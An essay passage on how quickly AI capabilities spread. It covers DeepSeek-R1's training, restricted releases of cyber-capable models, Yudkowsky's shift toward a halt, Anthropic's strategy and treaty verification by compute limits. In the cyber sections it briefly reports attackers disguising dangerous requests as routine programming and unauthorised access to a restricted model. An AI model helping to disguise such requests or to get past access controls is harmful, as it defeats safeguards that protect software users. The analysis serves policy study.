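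To decide how strongly to encourage each attempt, DeepSeek used a procedure called group relative policy optimisation, which it had introduced in early 2024, before o1 appeared. The procedure compares each attempt with the others in its group:

advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group

Suppose 4 of the 16 attempts are correct and score 1 point each, the rest score 0, and all of them use the right format. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so a correct attempt has an advantage of about +1.73 and a wrong one about −0.58. Training makes the steps in the correct attempts more likely and those in the wrong attempts less likely. If all 16 are right or all are wrong, the model learns nothing from that problem. Comparing attempts within the group removed the need for the second network that the older method used to estimate how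 well an attempt should have done.

During training, the model's score on AIME, a difficult American mathematics competition for school students, rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent. It reached 86.7 per cent when DeepSeek took the most common answer from several attempts. The model's answers grew longer, and it began to check its work and try other approaches, although DeepSeek had not shown it examples of people doing so. This first version mixed English with Chinese and was hard to read, so DeepSeek used several thousand examples and further training to turn it into R1.

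American officials questioned whether DeepSeek had found all this for itself. David Sacks, President Trump's AI adviser, claimed "substantial evidence" that DeepSeek had used distillation, which means training one model on another's answers, but Fortune (2025) noted that he gave no details. According to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*, DeepSeek told the reviewers of its paper that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models, but conceded that the underlying model had learned from the web, which already contained AI-written text. One reviewer, Lewis Tunstall, could not rule out copying, but thought other laboratories' attempts to reproduce the work showed that the method probably did not need it.

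Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, publicly acknowledged that DeepSeek had independently found some of the core ideas behind o1. He had no commercial reason to concede this, so his statement is good evidence. Moonshot AI, another Chinese company, described a similar method in the same week that DeepSeek described its own.

DeepSeek therefore probably worked out the main training method itself, but OpenAI had already made it public that reinforcement learning was worth pursuing on a large scale. The 130 days are how long the details stayed exclusive after the idea was public, and OpenAI had the idea earlier. In November 2023, Reuters reported that the company had a secret project called Q* that could solve some mathematical problems. If that was an early form of the same work, OpenAI kept its lead for at least 14 months, mostly before it announced anything.

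### How far open models trail

Anyone can download the weights of an open model. Its developer cannot take them back, and users can remove its safeguards. The delay before an open model matches a closed one therefore roughly measures how long a company can keep a capability from the public. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that open models trail the best closed ones by about four months.

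That is close to the interval between o1-preview and R1, but independent discovery is only one way to catch up. Developers of open models also read published research, hire people from other laboratories and may train their models on the answers of closed ones, which is called distillation. Sacks expected American companies to make distillation harder, which he thought would slow some of their imitators. If he was right, restricting a model could lengthen the lag, because imitators would have fewer of its answers to learn from.

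The estimate may understate how long a company has to prepare. Developers can train a model to do well on familiar tests, and such a model often disappoints on real work. Companies also use new models internally before releasing them, and a comparison of release dates leaves out that extra time. But the lag in one subject can be much shorter than the average, and a company worried about computer attacks needs to know the lag in that subject.

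A rival company may also catch up much sooner than an open model does. The danger from a rival's model is different from that of an open model, because the rival can keep its weights private, refuse dangerous requests and close the accounts of people who misuse the model.

### Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that was exceptionally good at finding software flaws and writing programs to exploit them. Anthropic did not offer the model to the public. It gave access through Project Glasswing to large companies, including Amazon, Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to about 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software. They were to use the model to find and repair flaws before attackers had a comparable tool.

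Anthropic reported that the model had already found thousands of serious flaws. One had existed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Two weeks later, Mozilla released a version of its Firefox browser that fixed 271 flaws the model had found. This benefit was much more concrete than any from delaying the release of GPT-2, and Shevlane and Dafoe's framework explains why. The defenders learned of the weaknesses, could repair them, and could send the repairs to users automatically.

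Fixing the flaws took much longer than finding them. When Anthropic made its announcement, developers had fully fixed fewer than one per cent of the flaws the model had found. People had to confirm each report, then write and test a fix, and volunteers maintain much of the software that companies depend on.

Security researchers commonly give a software maker 90 days to fix a flaw before they publish it. A four-month lead, which for Mythos Preview would have lasted until early August, covers those 90 days plus about a month for users to install the fix. By that measure, the lead was long enough for a well-staffed project such as Firefox, provided that the defenders found the flaw early, but too short for hospital machines, factory controllers and other equipment that owners rarely update.

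Anthropic's lead over other companies was much shorter. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 later in April, and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, found that it performed about as well as Mythos Preview on cyber tasks. Bloomberg also reported that month that a few unauthorised people had gained access to Mythos Preview through one of Anthropic's contractors. Neither event gave every attacker access to the model, but the defenders could not count on four months of exclusive access to such capabilities.

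### The cyber functions of GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra but restricted access to its advanced cyber capabilities. On 1 September 2026 it classified the model as its first to reach "Critical", the highest level of cyber risk in its safety rules. Two days later it began giving the model to selected organisations, with paying ChatGPT users to follow. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests. Axios reported that only a small group of testers would have the full cyber capabilities, and OpenAI plans to widen access through a programme called Daybreak.

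This approach lets the public use Astra for other work, but it requires OpenAI to recognise dangerous requests. An attacker may disguise one as routine programming, and a small company trying to test its own systems may be refused. If open models trail Astra by four months, the testers' lead will last until early January 2027. OpenAI could protect more software in that time by admitting more defenders, but each new user might misuse the model or lose control of an account.

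Anthropic and OpenAI each chose who would receive access. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* had proposed that a neutral board make such choices, partly because testers who depend on a developer for early access may hesitate to publish unflattering results. Software makers outside the first group have another reason to want a neutral board, because competitors with early access can fix their own products first.

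## Artificial intelligence: from opposing suppression to proposing a halt

In 1999 Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American AI theorist, argued that trying to suppress a dangerous technology only does more damage. He later helped to found MIRI, the non-profit that made secrecy its default in 2018. By 2023 he wanted governments to stop everyone from building AI more intelligent than people, by force if necessary. The AI company Anthropic shares many of his fears, but its founders chose to build advanced AI themselves because they expected others to build it anyway.

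### A principle of "Nonsuppression", 1999

On 1 September 1999 Edwin Evans wrote on the Extropians mailing list, a forum for enthusiasts of radical technology, that he would not object if governments banned assemblers, the molecule-building machines Drexler had described. He thought a ban might postpone a disaster, because nanotechnology would take a lot of money and organisation to develop. Yudkowsky, then 19, replied in *Principle of Nonsuppression* (1999) that people working towards smarter-than-human intelligence should perhaps adopt a rule against suppressing technology.

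He expected a ban to push the work towards hostile states and into hiding. In his examples, "Iraq gets nanotechnology instead of the US", or an AI project continues in secret without "public supervision and error correction". He also expected that if activists frightened politicians about nanotechnology, the politicians would notice AI and genetic engineering and regulate those too. He was still unsure about the principle, and considered a weaker version under which people would only promise not to start a suppression campaign.

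Den Otter (1999), a list member whose website suggested curbing AI research if necessary, called this defeatist. He thought that suppressing the spread of nuclear weapons had been "a great idea", and that without it "we probably wouldn't be here right now". He didn't expect armies to obey a civilian ban, but he thought frightened governments would guard their projects more closely, which would "buy us some time". When Yudkowsky asked who would get the time, Den Otter said all of mankind would.

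The nuclear example led Yudkowsky to narrow his claim. He now objected only to suppressing "the creation of a technology", meaning research and development, and was "fully in favor" of suppressing its proliferation to new users.

The history of nuclear weapons fits this distinction. Treaties and export controls have limited how many states have the bomb, but nobody prevented the first state from building it. The distinction is less useful for software, which people can copy at almost no cost. Den Otter thought that AI and nanotechnology would be much harder to contain than nuclear weapons, and that the best way to prevent their spread was therefore to hold them back as long as possible.

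Yudkowsky's extreme alternative was for Zyvex, an American nanotechnology company, to conquer the world as soon as it succeeded, so that nobody else could get the technology. He thought someone should have done the same with nuclear weapons. Den Otter replied that the United States had used up its bombs on Japan, that the Soviet army could have held out until the Soviets had their own, and that he would not trust America with absolute power. Restricting a technology to the group that creates it requires that group to be strong and decent enough to police the world, which was also the weak point of Drexler's plan.

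### The plan to build AI first

Yudkowsky opposed restrictions partly because he wanted to build AI himself. In *The Plan to Singularity* (2000) he called for a "seed AI", a program that would start out less intelligent than a person and redesign itself repeatedly, each time using the intelligence it had gained, until it surpassed people. He thought nanotechnology was the technology most likely to wipe out humanity and that a superhuman AI could prevent this. He therefore wanted to steer development so that AI arrived before nanotechnology, by 2010 and preferably by 2005.

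Yudkowsky also prepared for a ban. The project would keep copies of its work in several countries, move to Australia or China if it had to, and perhaps go underground, with anonymous programmers submitting encrypted code. He hoped legislators would abandon a ban if they saw it would only send the project overseas. He was right that a ban could drive research abroad and into secrecy, since he planned to do this himself. But a threat to evade a law is a reason to consider how to enforce it, and does not show that enforcement must fail.

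The plan fits badly with his concern about public supervision. In *The next 100 months*, a 1999 message, he described a future he hoped for in which his institute announces in 2007 that it is testing an AI. The press release is full of jargon and avoids the word "Singularity", his term for the creation of smarter-than-human intelligence. By April 2001 he had added a note to the plan saying that the institute no longer intended to develop the program openly and expected a private team to design it.

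### Yudkowsky's change of mind in 2002

In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001), Yudkowsky turned to the problem of giving an AI benevolent goals. He later wrote that even then he did not really believe he could fail. His 2008 essay *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* describes how this changed in late 2002, when he looked back at his 1997 proposals and saw that they would have been disastrous if anyone had carried them out.

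He had previously argued that if a project delayed to work on safety, careless projects would overtake it. Now he wrote, "My gaze shook free of rivals, and I saw the sheer blank wall." He still believed the rivals existed and might win, but he had realised that even the most careful competitor would not save anyone without knowing how to build a safe machine. He decided not to go ahead until he knew how.

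Shane Legg, who co-founded the AI company DeepMind two years later, objected in the comments that solving the safety problem would probably take longer than building the first powerful AI, so a developer who waited was unlikely to be first. He added that someone who studied safety without a concrete design would probably miss important things. Another reader replied that moving faster was pointless without knowing that the plan led to a good outcome. Legg was right that a cautious developer could lose the race, but his first objection gives no reason to think that winning would be safe. His second objection is harder to answer, and Anthropic later made it central to its strategy.

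Yudkowsky still did not propose a halt. In *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* (2006), a draft chapter for a 2008 Oxford University Press book, he sorted strategies by how many people had to cooperate. A single well-funded group can carry out a local strategy. A majoritarian strategy needs most of a legislature, a population or the world's governments. A unanimous strategy fails if even a small group refuses. He thought that a local strategy could often speed up a good technology, that slowing a bad one required a majoritarian strategy, which was difficult, and that halting one usually required a unanimous strategy, which was impossible.

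He therefore favoured a local strategy, in which one group would build a safe superhuman AI before anyone built an unsafe one. He expected sharp jumps in AI's intelligence, so he thought the first superhuman system might determine what happened to everyone. By this time he no longer believed that AI would be safe by default, but he still thought a halt could not be enforced.

### From a race to a worldwide halt

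By 2023 the local strategy had failed by its own standard, because companies were making rapid progress with neural networks whose inner workings nobody understood well, and MIRI had no safe alternative. Yudkowsky (2023) wrote in *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, a March article for *Time*, that the most likely result of building superhuman AI under anything like current conditions was that everyone on Earth would die. He thought solving the problem could easily take thirty years.

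He called for an indefinite worldwide moratorium on large training runs, with no exception for governments or armies. Governments would shut down the large clusters of graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that companies use to train AI, and track every new GPU sold. They would also limit the computing power anyone could use for training and lower the limit as methods improved. He wrote that if a country outside the agreement built a cluster, the countries inside it should be willing to destroy the cluster by airstrike, even at some risk of nuclear war.

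His view of competitors had barely changed. He still expected AI developers to continue unless someone stopped them, and described researchers who privately feared catastrophe but kept working because others would carry on if they resigned. He had changed his mind most about whether anyone could build the technology safely. In 1999 he worried that a ban would let Iraq build it before the United States. That objection to a ban no longer applies if superhuman AI kills everyone regardless of who builds it.

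His view of enforcement also changed, though later and less. In 2006 he thought a halt required everyone's consent. In 2023 he proposed that a coalition should coerce anyone who refused, which it can do only if it can find the equipment. He did not claim that governments were likely to agree.

The argument depends heavily on the probability of disaster. On the LessWrong forum, a reader of *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough* wrote that nearly everyone would think its proposals deranged if the risk were about 1 per cent, and would support a crusade against AI if it were above 50 per cent. On the Effective Altruism Forum, another reader objected that the proposals extend to attacking even nuclear powers, and saw the article as a warning about where crude calculations of consequences can lead. An attack on a nuclear state could soon kill millions of people, and its purpose would be to prevent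 a larger disaster whose likelihood experts dispute.

In September 2025 Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. As MIRI summarises it, the book argues for a strong international agreement against developing superintelligence, meaning AI far smarter than people at every mental task. An online companion, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, offers sample clauses, although its authors say they are not policymakers and do not know international law well.

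MIRI's researchers then wrote a fuller version, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). They argue that even a 10 per cent chance of human extinction would justify a halt. That premise is easier to accept than Yudkowsky's near-certainty, but it revives part of his 1999 objection. If a careful developer has a 90 per cent chance of success, it matters again whether that developer or a hostile state goes first. At that level of risk, the case for a halt depends more on whether a treaty would stop both.

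### Anthropic's case for building at the frontier

Former OpenAI employees, including Dario Amodei, founded Anthropic in 2021. The company describes its strategy as a bet that, if powerful AI is coming regardless, developers who care about safety should be among the leaders rather than leave the lead to people who care less. This is a rediscovery argument about building a technology, and it implies that a worried developer should take part.

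In *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023), Anthropic argues that safety research needs the most advanced models because some dangers may appear only in very capable systems, and some safety methods may work only on them. Researchers with small models could therefore spend years on the wrong problems. A leading company can also show rivals that a precaution is affordable, and governments are more likely to listen to it. It has to sell its models to pay for them, which makes it a competitor too.

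There is some evidence that rivals follow Anthropic's example. In September 2023 it published a safety policy that tied precautions to what its models could do, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind published comparable policies within nine months. Anthropic also could not have given software makers a head start through the restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview if it had stayed far behind its rivals.

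Critics reply that each new competitor speeds up the race. In February 2023 Satya Nadella, the head of Microsoft, said he wanted people to know that his company had made Google "dance" by adding AI to its search engine. Anthropic had been more cautious. It trained its first Claude model in 2022 but held it back until after OpenAI's ChatGPT had started a rush of competing products. But in March 2024 it released Claude 3 and reported that the largest version beat OpenAI's GPT-4 on many tests. Some critics had believed that Anthropic would avoid advancing the state of the art.

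The founders of several rival companies began with similar fears. Sam Altman called superhuman AI "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity" in 2015, the year he co-founded OpenAI. According to Scher and colleagues, Elon Musk has indicated that he joined the race because it would happen without him. Each founder may have been right that staying out would not stop the others, but together their decisions produced more well-funded competitors, which made the claim that AI was coming anyway partly self-fulfilling.

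Made-up figures show what the two sides need to establish. Suppose a careless developer has a 40 per cent chance of causing a disaster and a careful one has a 10 per cent chance. If the careful developer joins the race, it has an even chance of finishing first.

| What happens | Risk if the careful developer finishes first | Risk if the careless one does | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| The careful developer stays out | – | 40% | 40% |
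| It joins without speeding up the race | 10% | 40% | 25% |
| It joins, and haste adds 10 points to both risks | 20% | 50% | 35% |
| It joins, and haste adds 20 points to both risks | 30% | 60% | 45% |

With these figures, joining helps as long as the extra haste adds less than 15 percentage points. If the starting risks were 95 and 90 per cent, joining would lower the overall risk by only 2.5 points even if it caused no haste. Yudkowsky's position is close to that second case. Amodei has more reason to think it matters who wins, since Scher and colleagues quote him as putting the chance of a civilisation-scale catastrophe at between 10 and 25 per cent. Nobody has measured how much haste Anthropic has caused, which depends partly on where its staff and investors would have gone instead.

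### The pause commitment of 2023 and its removal

In a 2023 policy, Anthropic limited this strategy by promising to pause training if its models' dangerous capabilities got ahead of its safeguards. This self-imposed condition let the company argue that it would compete only while it could do so safely.

Version 3.0 of the policy took effect on 24 February 2026 and removed that promise. Semafor and Transformer reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. The new version relies on published safety plans and reports on the risks of Anthropic's models.

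The change follows from the company's original argument. If Anthropic stopped alone while a less careful rival was close behind, the rival would take the lead and Anthropic would lose the position that was supposed to make it useful. Public reports can also give governments and other companies information that a quiet pause would not.

But the original promise mattered most in a close race, when a company has the strongest motive to accept a danger it would otherwise avoid. Under the new condition, Anthropic's caution depends on how fast its rivals move. The condition might seldom require a pause, because leads in AI are often short. OpenAI, for example, matched Mythos Preview's cyber abilities within weeks. Drexler's plan didn't say what a careful leader should do if its lead became too small. Anthropic's revised policy suggests that such a company will continue, and that a promise to halt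 needs to bind its competitors as well.

### Can governments verify a halt?

Drexler objected that a worldwide ban had no natural stopping point and that inspectors could not rule out a secret laboratory. Both objections are weaker for modern AI, because companies train the leading models on thousands of specialised chips in data centres that use large amounts of electricity.

Scher and colleagues propose limits based on the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Developers could train freely up to 10²² operations. Between 10²² and 10²⁴ they would need approval and monitoring, and above 10²⁴ training would be illegal. They estimate that training DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations, so no one could train a new model on that scale, though people could keep using existing models above the limit.

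This line is arbitrary. The authors acknowledge that nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous system, so they set the line low. But inspectors can estimate a quantity of computing much more easily than they can judge whether a biochemistry experiment leads towards an assembler, so the lack of a natural stopping point is less of a problem.

To deal with secret laboratories, governments would trace existing chips through sales records, electricity use, intelligence and tips from employees. They would also track new chips from the few factories able to make them. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be kept in a monitored building. Inspectors would need physical access at first, because devices that reliably monitor a chip's use are still in early development.

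A rough calculation shows why that limit might work. If each H100 performs 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, 16 of them would take about two years to reach 10²⁴ operations. They could pass 10²², where developers need approval, in about a week. Small hidden clusters could therefore break the monitoring rule long before they could train a model at the forbidden scale.

A government could also break the treaty openly by expelling the inspectors and using chips it already had, which would leave others little time to respond. Scher and colleagues estimate that a state might need a decade or longer to rebuild if the coalition destroyed existing chips and the capacity to make more. They propose keeping the chips so that people can go on using today's AI. The coalition would respond to a violation first with diplomacy and sanctions, then with other means of disrupting the project.

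The treaty also needs broad membership. The authors estimate that a pause in the United States alone would last about six months before a Chinese company caught up. An agreement between the two countries without worldwide enforcement might hold for a couple of years before another developer caught up. Few others have tried to estimate how much delay a halt would provide. These estimates cover only the time needed to reach today's frontier, and nobody knows how much longer the next developer would need to reach superintelligence.

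### Algorithmic progress

The main objection to a limit on computing is that researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less of it. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of operations needed to train a model of a given ability falls by two-thirds each year. If that continued, 16 chips could soon be enough to train the models the treaty was supposed to prevent.

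| Years of progress | Operations needed to match a 10²⁴ run today | Time on 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁴ | 2 years |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10²³ | 80 days |
| 4 | 1.2 × 10²² | 9 days |
| 6 | 1.4 × 10²¹ | 1 day |

Yudkowsky's answer in 2023 was to keep lowering the limit. But inspectors would then have to monitor smaller and smaller clusters, and eventually home computers. Scher and colleagues doubt that such monitoring could work and think it would be wrong to try. Progress can also come in jumps. By one estimate they cite, the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, cut the computing needed by a factor of about seven, as much as nearly two years of ordinary progress would. A method that did not use neural networks might need far less computing, and chip inspectors might never notice it.

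The authors therefore want to ban research that leads towards superintelligence, as well as research that would make the treaty harder to verify. They think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do this research, so governments could interview them, protect whistleblowers and gather intelligence. Inspectors would also check that medium-sized training runs used approved methods. Work on narrow applications such as self-driving cars could continue.

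This raises Drexler's problem again, because one researcher can work on an idea with a pen, without using electricity that would reveal the work. The rule would also have to separate forbidden research from useful work on narrow AI, which often uses the same methods. Yudkowsky warned in 1999 that restrictions on one technology would spread to others, and Scher and colleagues allow for extending their restrictions to new approaches to AI.

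Research might slow under a halt even if some people ignored the ban. The estimate of a threefold improvement each year comes from a period when companies were hiring more researchers and testing ideas on increasingly large clusters. Without those clusters, researchers working in secret would find it harder to learn which ideas worked at large scale. The table therefore probably overstates how fast a well-enforced treaty would weaken, although a government that secretly kept a large cluster would still be dangerous.

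AI systems that do AI research could make a halt harder to enforce. Scher and colleagues warn that once such a system exists, inspectors would have to control how people use existing models as well as how they train new ones, because the system could find better methods by itself. In September 2026 Amodei wrote that this kind of self-improvement was "starting to happen across the industry". If so, the treaty drafted in 2025 would already need the more intrusive controls that its drafters hoped to avoid.

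A treaty would also create a political risk. Governments would track researchers and decide who could use large computers, and an authoritarian government might use these powers against its critics. Scher and colleagues reply that without a treaty, as few as one to ten people might control a superintelligence. That danger is serious, but it does not remove the risk of government abuse, which could begin as soon as the treaty took effect.

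### Bans, conditional halts and a slower pace

People who call for "a pause" can mean quite different things.

| Proposal | What developers would do | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Ban | Stop building a defined kind of AI until people have met agreed conditions | Someone must enforce it on those who refuse |
| Conditional halt | Continue until evidence shows that the danger is too great | Someone must recognise the danger in time and act on it |
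| Slower pace | Continue, with more time for checks between advances | Rivals must slow down too |

The best-known early request was a March 2023 open letter that asked all AI laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Business Insider reported 1,125 signatures in the first days, including those of Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. Yudkowsky considered the pause better than nothing but refused to sign because he thought the letter asked for too little. No leading company announced a pause in response, and Musk launched his own AI company, xAI, four months later.

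*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) contains a draft treaty that would forbid systems above one computing limit, regulate developers above another, and ban AI of human level or higher. The Existential Risk Observatory, a non-profit, proposed a conditional treaty in which countries would pause once government AI safety institutes judged the risks unacceptable. Countries may be more willing to sign a conditional treaty because they would not have to stop immediately. But Scher and colleagues argue that researchers cannot reliably predict when a dangerous ability will appear, so the institutes might discover it only after someone had trained the system.

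In October 2025 a statement organised by the Future of Life Institute, which had also published the 2023 letter, called for a ban on developing superintelligence. The ban would last until there was broad scientific consensus that development could proceed safely and controllably, and strong public support for it. The 2023 letter had instead named a minimum period for a pause. The AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio signed the 2025 statement, which did not specify how to enforce the ban or who would decide whether scientists had reached a consensus.

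By the summer of 2026 the debate had also turned to the speed of AI development. An open letter titled "Pacing the Frontier" appeared in July, and on 12 September Amodei published an essay titled "We Must Pace the Frontier". He proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and seeking cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed to accepting outside evaluators without waiting for others. Altman agreed that the industry needed to pace the frontier and promised that OpenAI would match Anthropic's commitment. Musk posted "Dario is right".

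Amodei's proposal that competitors slow down together fits the change Anthropic made in February, when it stopped promising to halt alone. Altman's promise is evidence that a leading company can influence its rivals, at least on a precaution that doesn't require anyone to give up a lead. Agreeing on a slower pace would be much harder. Companies would have to define what they were slowing and check that the others complied, and competition law might forbid the agreement unless governments approved it.

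Some opponents think delay would do too much harm. On LessWrong, a critic of Yudkowsky's *Time* article predicted technological stagnation and lost progress against ageing, and warned of "GPU imperialism" by the countries that controlled the chips. Others have accepted that AI is dangerous but doubted that governments could regulate it without starting an arms race. *Regulation and AI Risk* cites John McGinnis, who argued in 2010, partly for this reason, that governments should leave AI development unregulated and fund research instead.

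Amodei's essay met opposition within days. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, implied that the industry as a whole didn't need to slow down, and noted that Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety concerns. President Donald Trump said that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president, and later that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes".

On 29 September Trump vowed never to "stifle" AI, but also signed an accord with six technology companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, on internal controls and outside auditors. The accord is voluntary and has no legal force. Scher and colleagues' treaty would need the United States to lead it with China and to help stop countries that refused to join.

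## How soon a withheld idea is found again

Joliot in 1939, Drexler in 1986 and the founders of Anthropic in 2021 all expected other people to do the work if they held back, but none of them had measured how long that would take. Sociologists and historians have collected cases of simultaneous discovery for about a century, and governments have since disclosed some ideas they had kept secret, along with dates. This evidence allows a rough estimate of how long it takes for a withheld idea to be found again.

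### Lists of simultaneous discoveries

Examples of two people independently inventing the same thing at about the same time are easy to find. Brian Potter begins *How Common Is Multiple Invention?* with Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray, who both took a telephone to the patent office on 14 February 1876, Bell a few hours before Gray. Thomas Edison and Joseph Swan both patented light bulbs in 1880, and Jack Kilby and Robert Noyce both patented integrated circuits in 1959.

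The sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas published the best-known early list of parallel discoveries in 1922. According to Kelly (2010), in *Convergence*, they searched scientists' biographies, letters and notebooks and listed 148 made between 1420 and 1901. AcaWiki's *Are Inventions Inevitable?* summarises their conclusion that an invention becomes inevitable once its preconditions exist, and does not depend on any one inventor. For example, at least six men claimed to have independently had the idea of running a railway on electricity, and Ogburn and Thomas asked whether the electric railway was not inevitable once people had railways and electric motors.

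In 1961 the sociologist Robert Merton reported on 264 multiple discoveries that he had studied with Elinor Barber. Two people made 179 of them, three people made 51, four made 17, and five or more made the remaining 17. In about a fifth of the cases, the discoverers were within a year of each other. In about a third, they were ten years or more apart, so long delays were common even among ideas known to have been found again.

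In a passage quoted in *Classics in Historiography of Science*, Merton also claimed that all scientific discoveries are "in principle multiples". He thought that discoveries with a single discoverer were the ones that needed explaining, and that many had only one because the others stopped work when the first person published. Merton (1963) added that the idea of multiple discovery had itself been discovered many times, by scientists, historians, lawyers, Marxists and anti-Marxists.

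In his argument, Merton used the example of the physicist and chemist Henry Cavendish, who left many of his results in notebooks that nobody read until long after his death. Other people later made the same discoveries. In the early 1770s Cavendish showed that the force between electric charges falls with the square of the distance, and Charles-Augustin de Coulomb published that law about 12 years later, in 1785. In 1781 Cavendish found that the current through a conductor is proportional to the electrical force driving it, and Georg Ohm published that law 46 years later, in 1827.

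### Objections to the lists

The lists show that rediscovery happens but not how often, because their compilers looked for discoveries made more than once and had no reason to record the rest.

In 1963 the historian of science Derek Price showed how much this could matter by imagining 1,000 blindfolded people who each reach for one of 1,000 apples. By chance, two people will reach for the same apple in about 184 cases, three in 61 and four in 15, which is close to Merton's 179, 51 and 17. But about 368 apples will attract only one person, and another 368 will attract nobody. Merton's counts are therefore roughly what chance would produce in a world where most discoveries had only one discoverer. In that world, each discoverer would have about a 63 per cent chance of sharing the discovery with someone else. The resemblance does not prove that science works this way, and Price's model leaves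 out how long it takes for a second person to make the same discovery.

People also disagree about what counts as the same discovery. Ogburn and Thomas named five men, each supposedly the sole inventor of the steamboat. Jouffroy ran his boat in 1783, and Fulton ran his in 1807 after studying earlier attempts. The historian Thomas Kuhn examined 12 people who had contributed to the idea that energy is conserved, and concluded that no two had said the same thing. So someone who finds an idea similar to a dangerous one may miss the dangerous part, as McMillan and Abelson did with plutonium in 1940.

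Scientists who read the same journals are not independent for the purpose of judging secrecy. Two of them may solve a problem in the same month because both read the same paper the year before. If its author had withheld it, both might have failed. The groups that detected neutrons from fission within weeks of each other in 1939 were all following up Hahn and Strassmann's published result.

*Final Multiple Discovery* (2026) also reports the criticism that the theory neglects individual scientists' education, focus and passion, and does not account for discoveries made only once. This matters to someone deciding whether to withhold an idea, because one that anyone in the field could have had will probably be found again sooner than one that needed an unusual combination of skills.

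### Races in modern science

The economists Ryan Hill and Carolyn Stein avoided some of these problems by studying structural biology, in which researchers work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. They deposit each structure in the Protein Data Bank, a shared database that records the date and usually keeps the structure confidential until the paper comes out. A second team that deposits the same protein before the first team's structure becomes public cannot have copied the result. Hill and Stein used these dates to identify races between teams and compare the winners with the losers.

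Most of the losing teams still published, and their papers received about 20 per cent fewer citations than the winners'. A team that comes second therefore has good reason to finish. If the winner of such a race had withheld its structure, the loser would probably have published it soon afterwards.

Rediscovery in structural biology is close to the fastest anyone could expect, because researchers can all see which proteins are worth studying and they use similar methods. A person with a dangerous idea may have asked a question that nobody else is asking, in which case nobody is competing to answer it first.

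Michaël Bikard, who studies innovation, used an algorithm to find pairs of matching discoveries across many sciences. It searches for two papers that later papers repeatedly cite side by side, which suggests that researchers regard them as reporting the same result. He uses the pairs to compare what happens to one idea in two settings, such as a university and a company. His method depends less than Merton's on one scholar's judgement of which discoveries are the same. But it can detect a pair only if both teams published, so it gives no estimate of how many discoveries were made by only one team.

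### Public-key cryptography at GCHQ

Neither study follows an idea that its discoverers deliberately hid. The best-documented example of such an idea is public-key cryptography, because the British government later released the papers. Before the 1970s, two people had to share a secret key before they could exchange secret messages. With public-key cryptography, the recipient publishes one key, which anyone can use to lock a message, and keeps the key that unlocks it secret.

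James Ellis worked at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency. In *The history of Non-Secret Encryption*, he recalls that in the 1960s everyone, including him, thought it obvious that secure communication needed a shared secret, so nobody had an incentive to look for an alternative. Then he came across a Bell Telephone report of October 1944. Its unknown author proposed that a person receiving a call add noise to the line to hide the caller's voice, then subtract the noise. The system was impractical, but it required no shared secret. One night Ellis asked himself whether ordinary encryption could work the same way, and within minutes proved that it could.

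His proof used three imaginary tables, which an eavesdropper could also have. The recipient picks a random number, looks it up in the first table, and openly sends the number found there. The sender uses the second table to combine this number with the message, and sends back the result. The recipient then uses the third table and the random number to recover the message. If the tables are so large and irregular that nobody can work backwards to the random number, the eavesdropper cannot recover the message.

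Ellis considered himself weak at number theory and left the search for a practical version to others. Clifford Cocks found one in November 1973. The recipient multiplies two large prime numbers, P and Q, and sends the product, N. The sender raises the message to the power N, divides by N and sends the remainder. Anyone who knows P and Q can recover the message, but an eavesdropper would have to work them out from N, which is extremely hard when the primes are large.

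For example, if the primes are 5 and 7, N is 35. To send the message 2, the sender divides 2³⁵ by 35 and transmits the remainder, 18. The recipient finds the number that, multiplied by 5, leaves 1 when divided by 6 (one less than the prime 7). That number is 5, so the recipient divides 18⁵ by 7, which leaves 2. Swapping the primes gives 18³, which also leaves 2 when divided by 5, so the message was 2.

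Malcolm Williamson, also at GCHQ, found two more methods. In one, the sender and recipient exchange three messages, each adding and later removing their own layer of encryption. In the other, they create a shared key by openly exchanging numbers. Suppose they agree to use powers of 2 and keep only the remainders after dividing by 11. One secretly picks 3 and sends 2³, which is 8. The other secretly picks 4 and sends 2⁴, which leaves 5. The first raises 5 to the power 3, the second raises 8 to the power 4, and both get a remainder of 4, which is their shared key. With very large numbers, an eavesdropper who saw only the two numbers exchanged could not find the key.

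Researchers outside GCHQ later published all of these ideas. Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman, at Stanford, described public-key cryptography and the exchange of powers. Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman, at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, found the method now called RSA, which includes Cocks's method as a special case.

| Step | At GCHQ | In public | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
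| The idea that encryption needs no shared secret | Ellis, January 1970 | Diffie and Hellman, June 1976 | 6 years 5 months |
| A working method based on two primes | Cocks, 20 November 1973 | Rivest, Shamir and Adleman, 4 April 1977 | 3 years 4 months |
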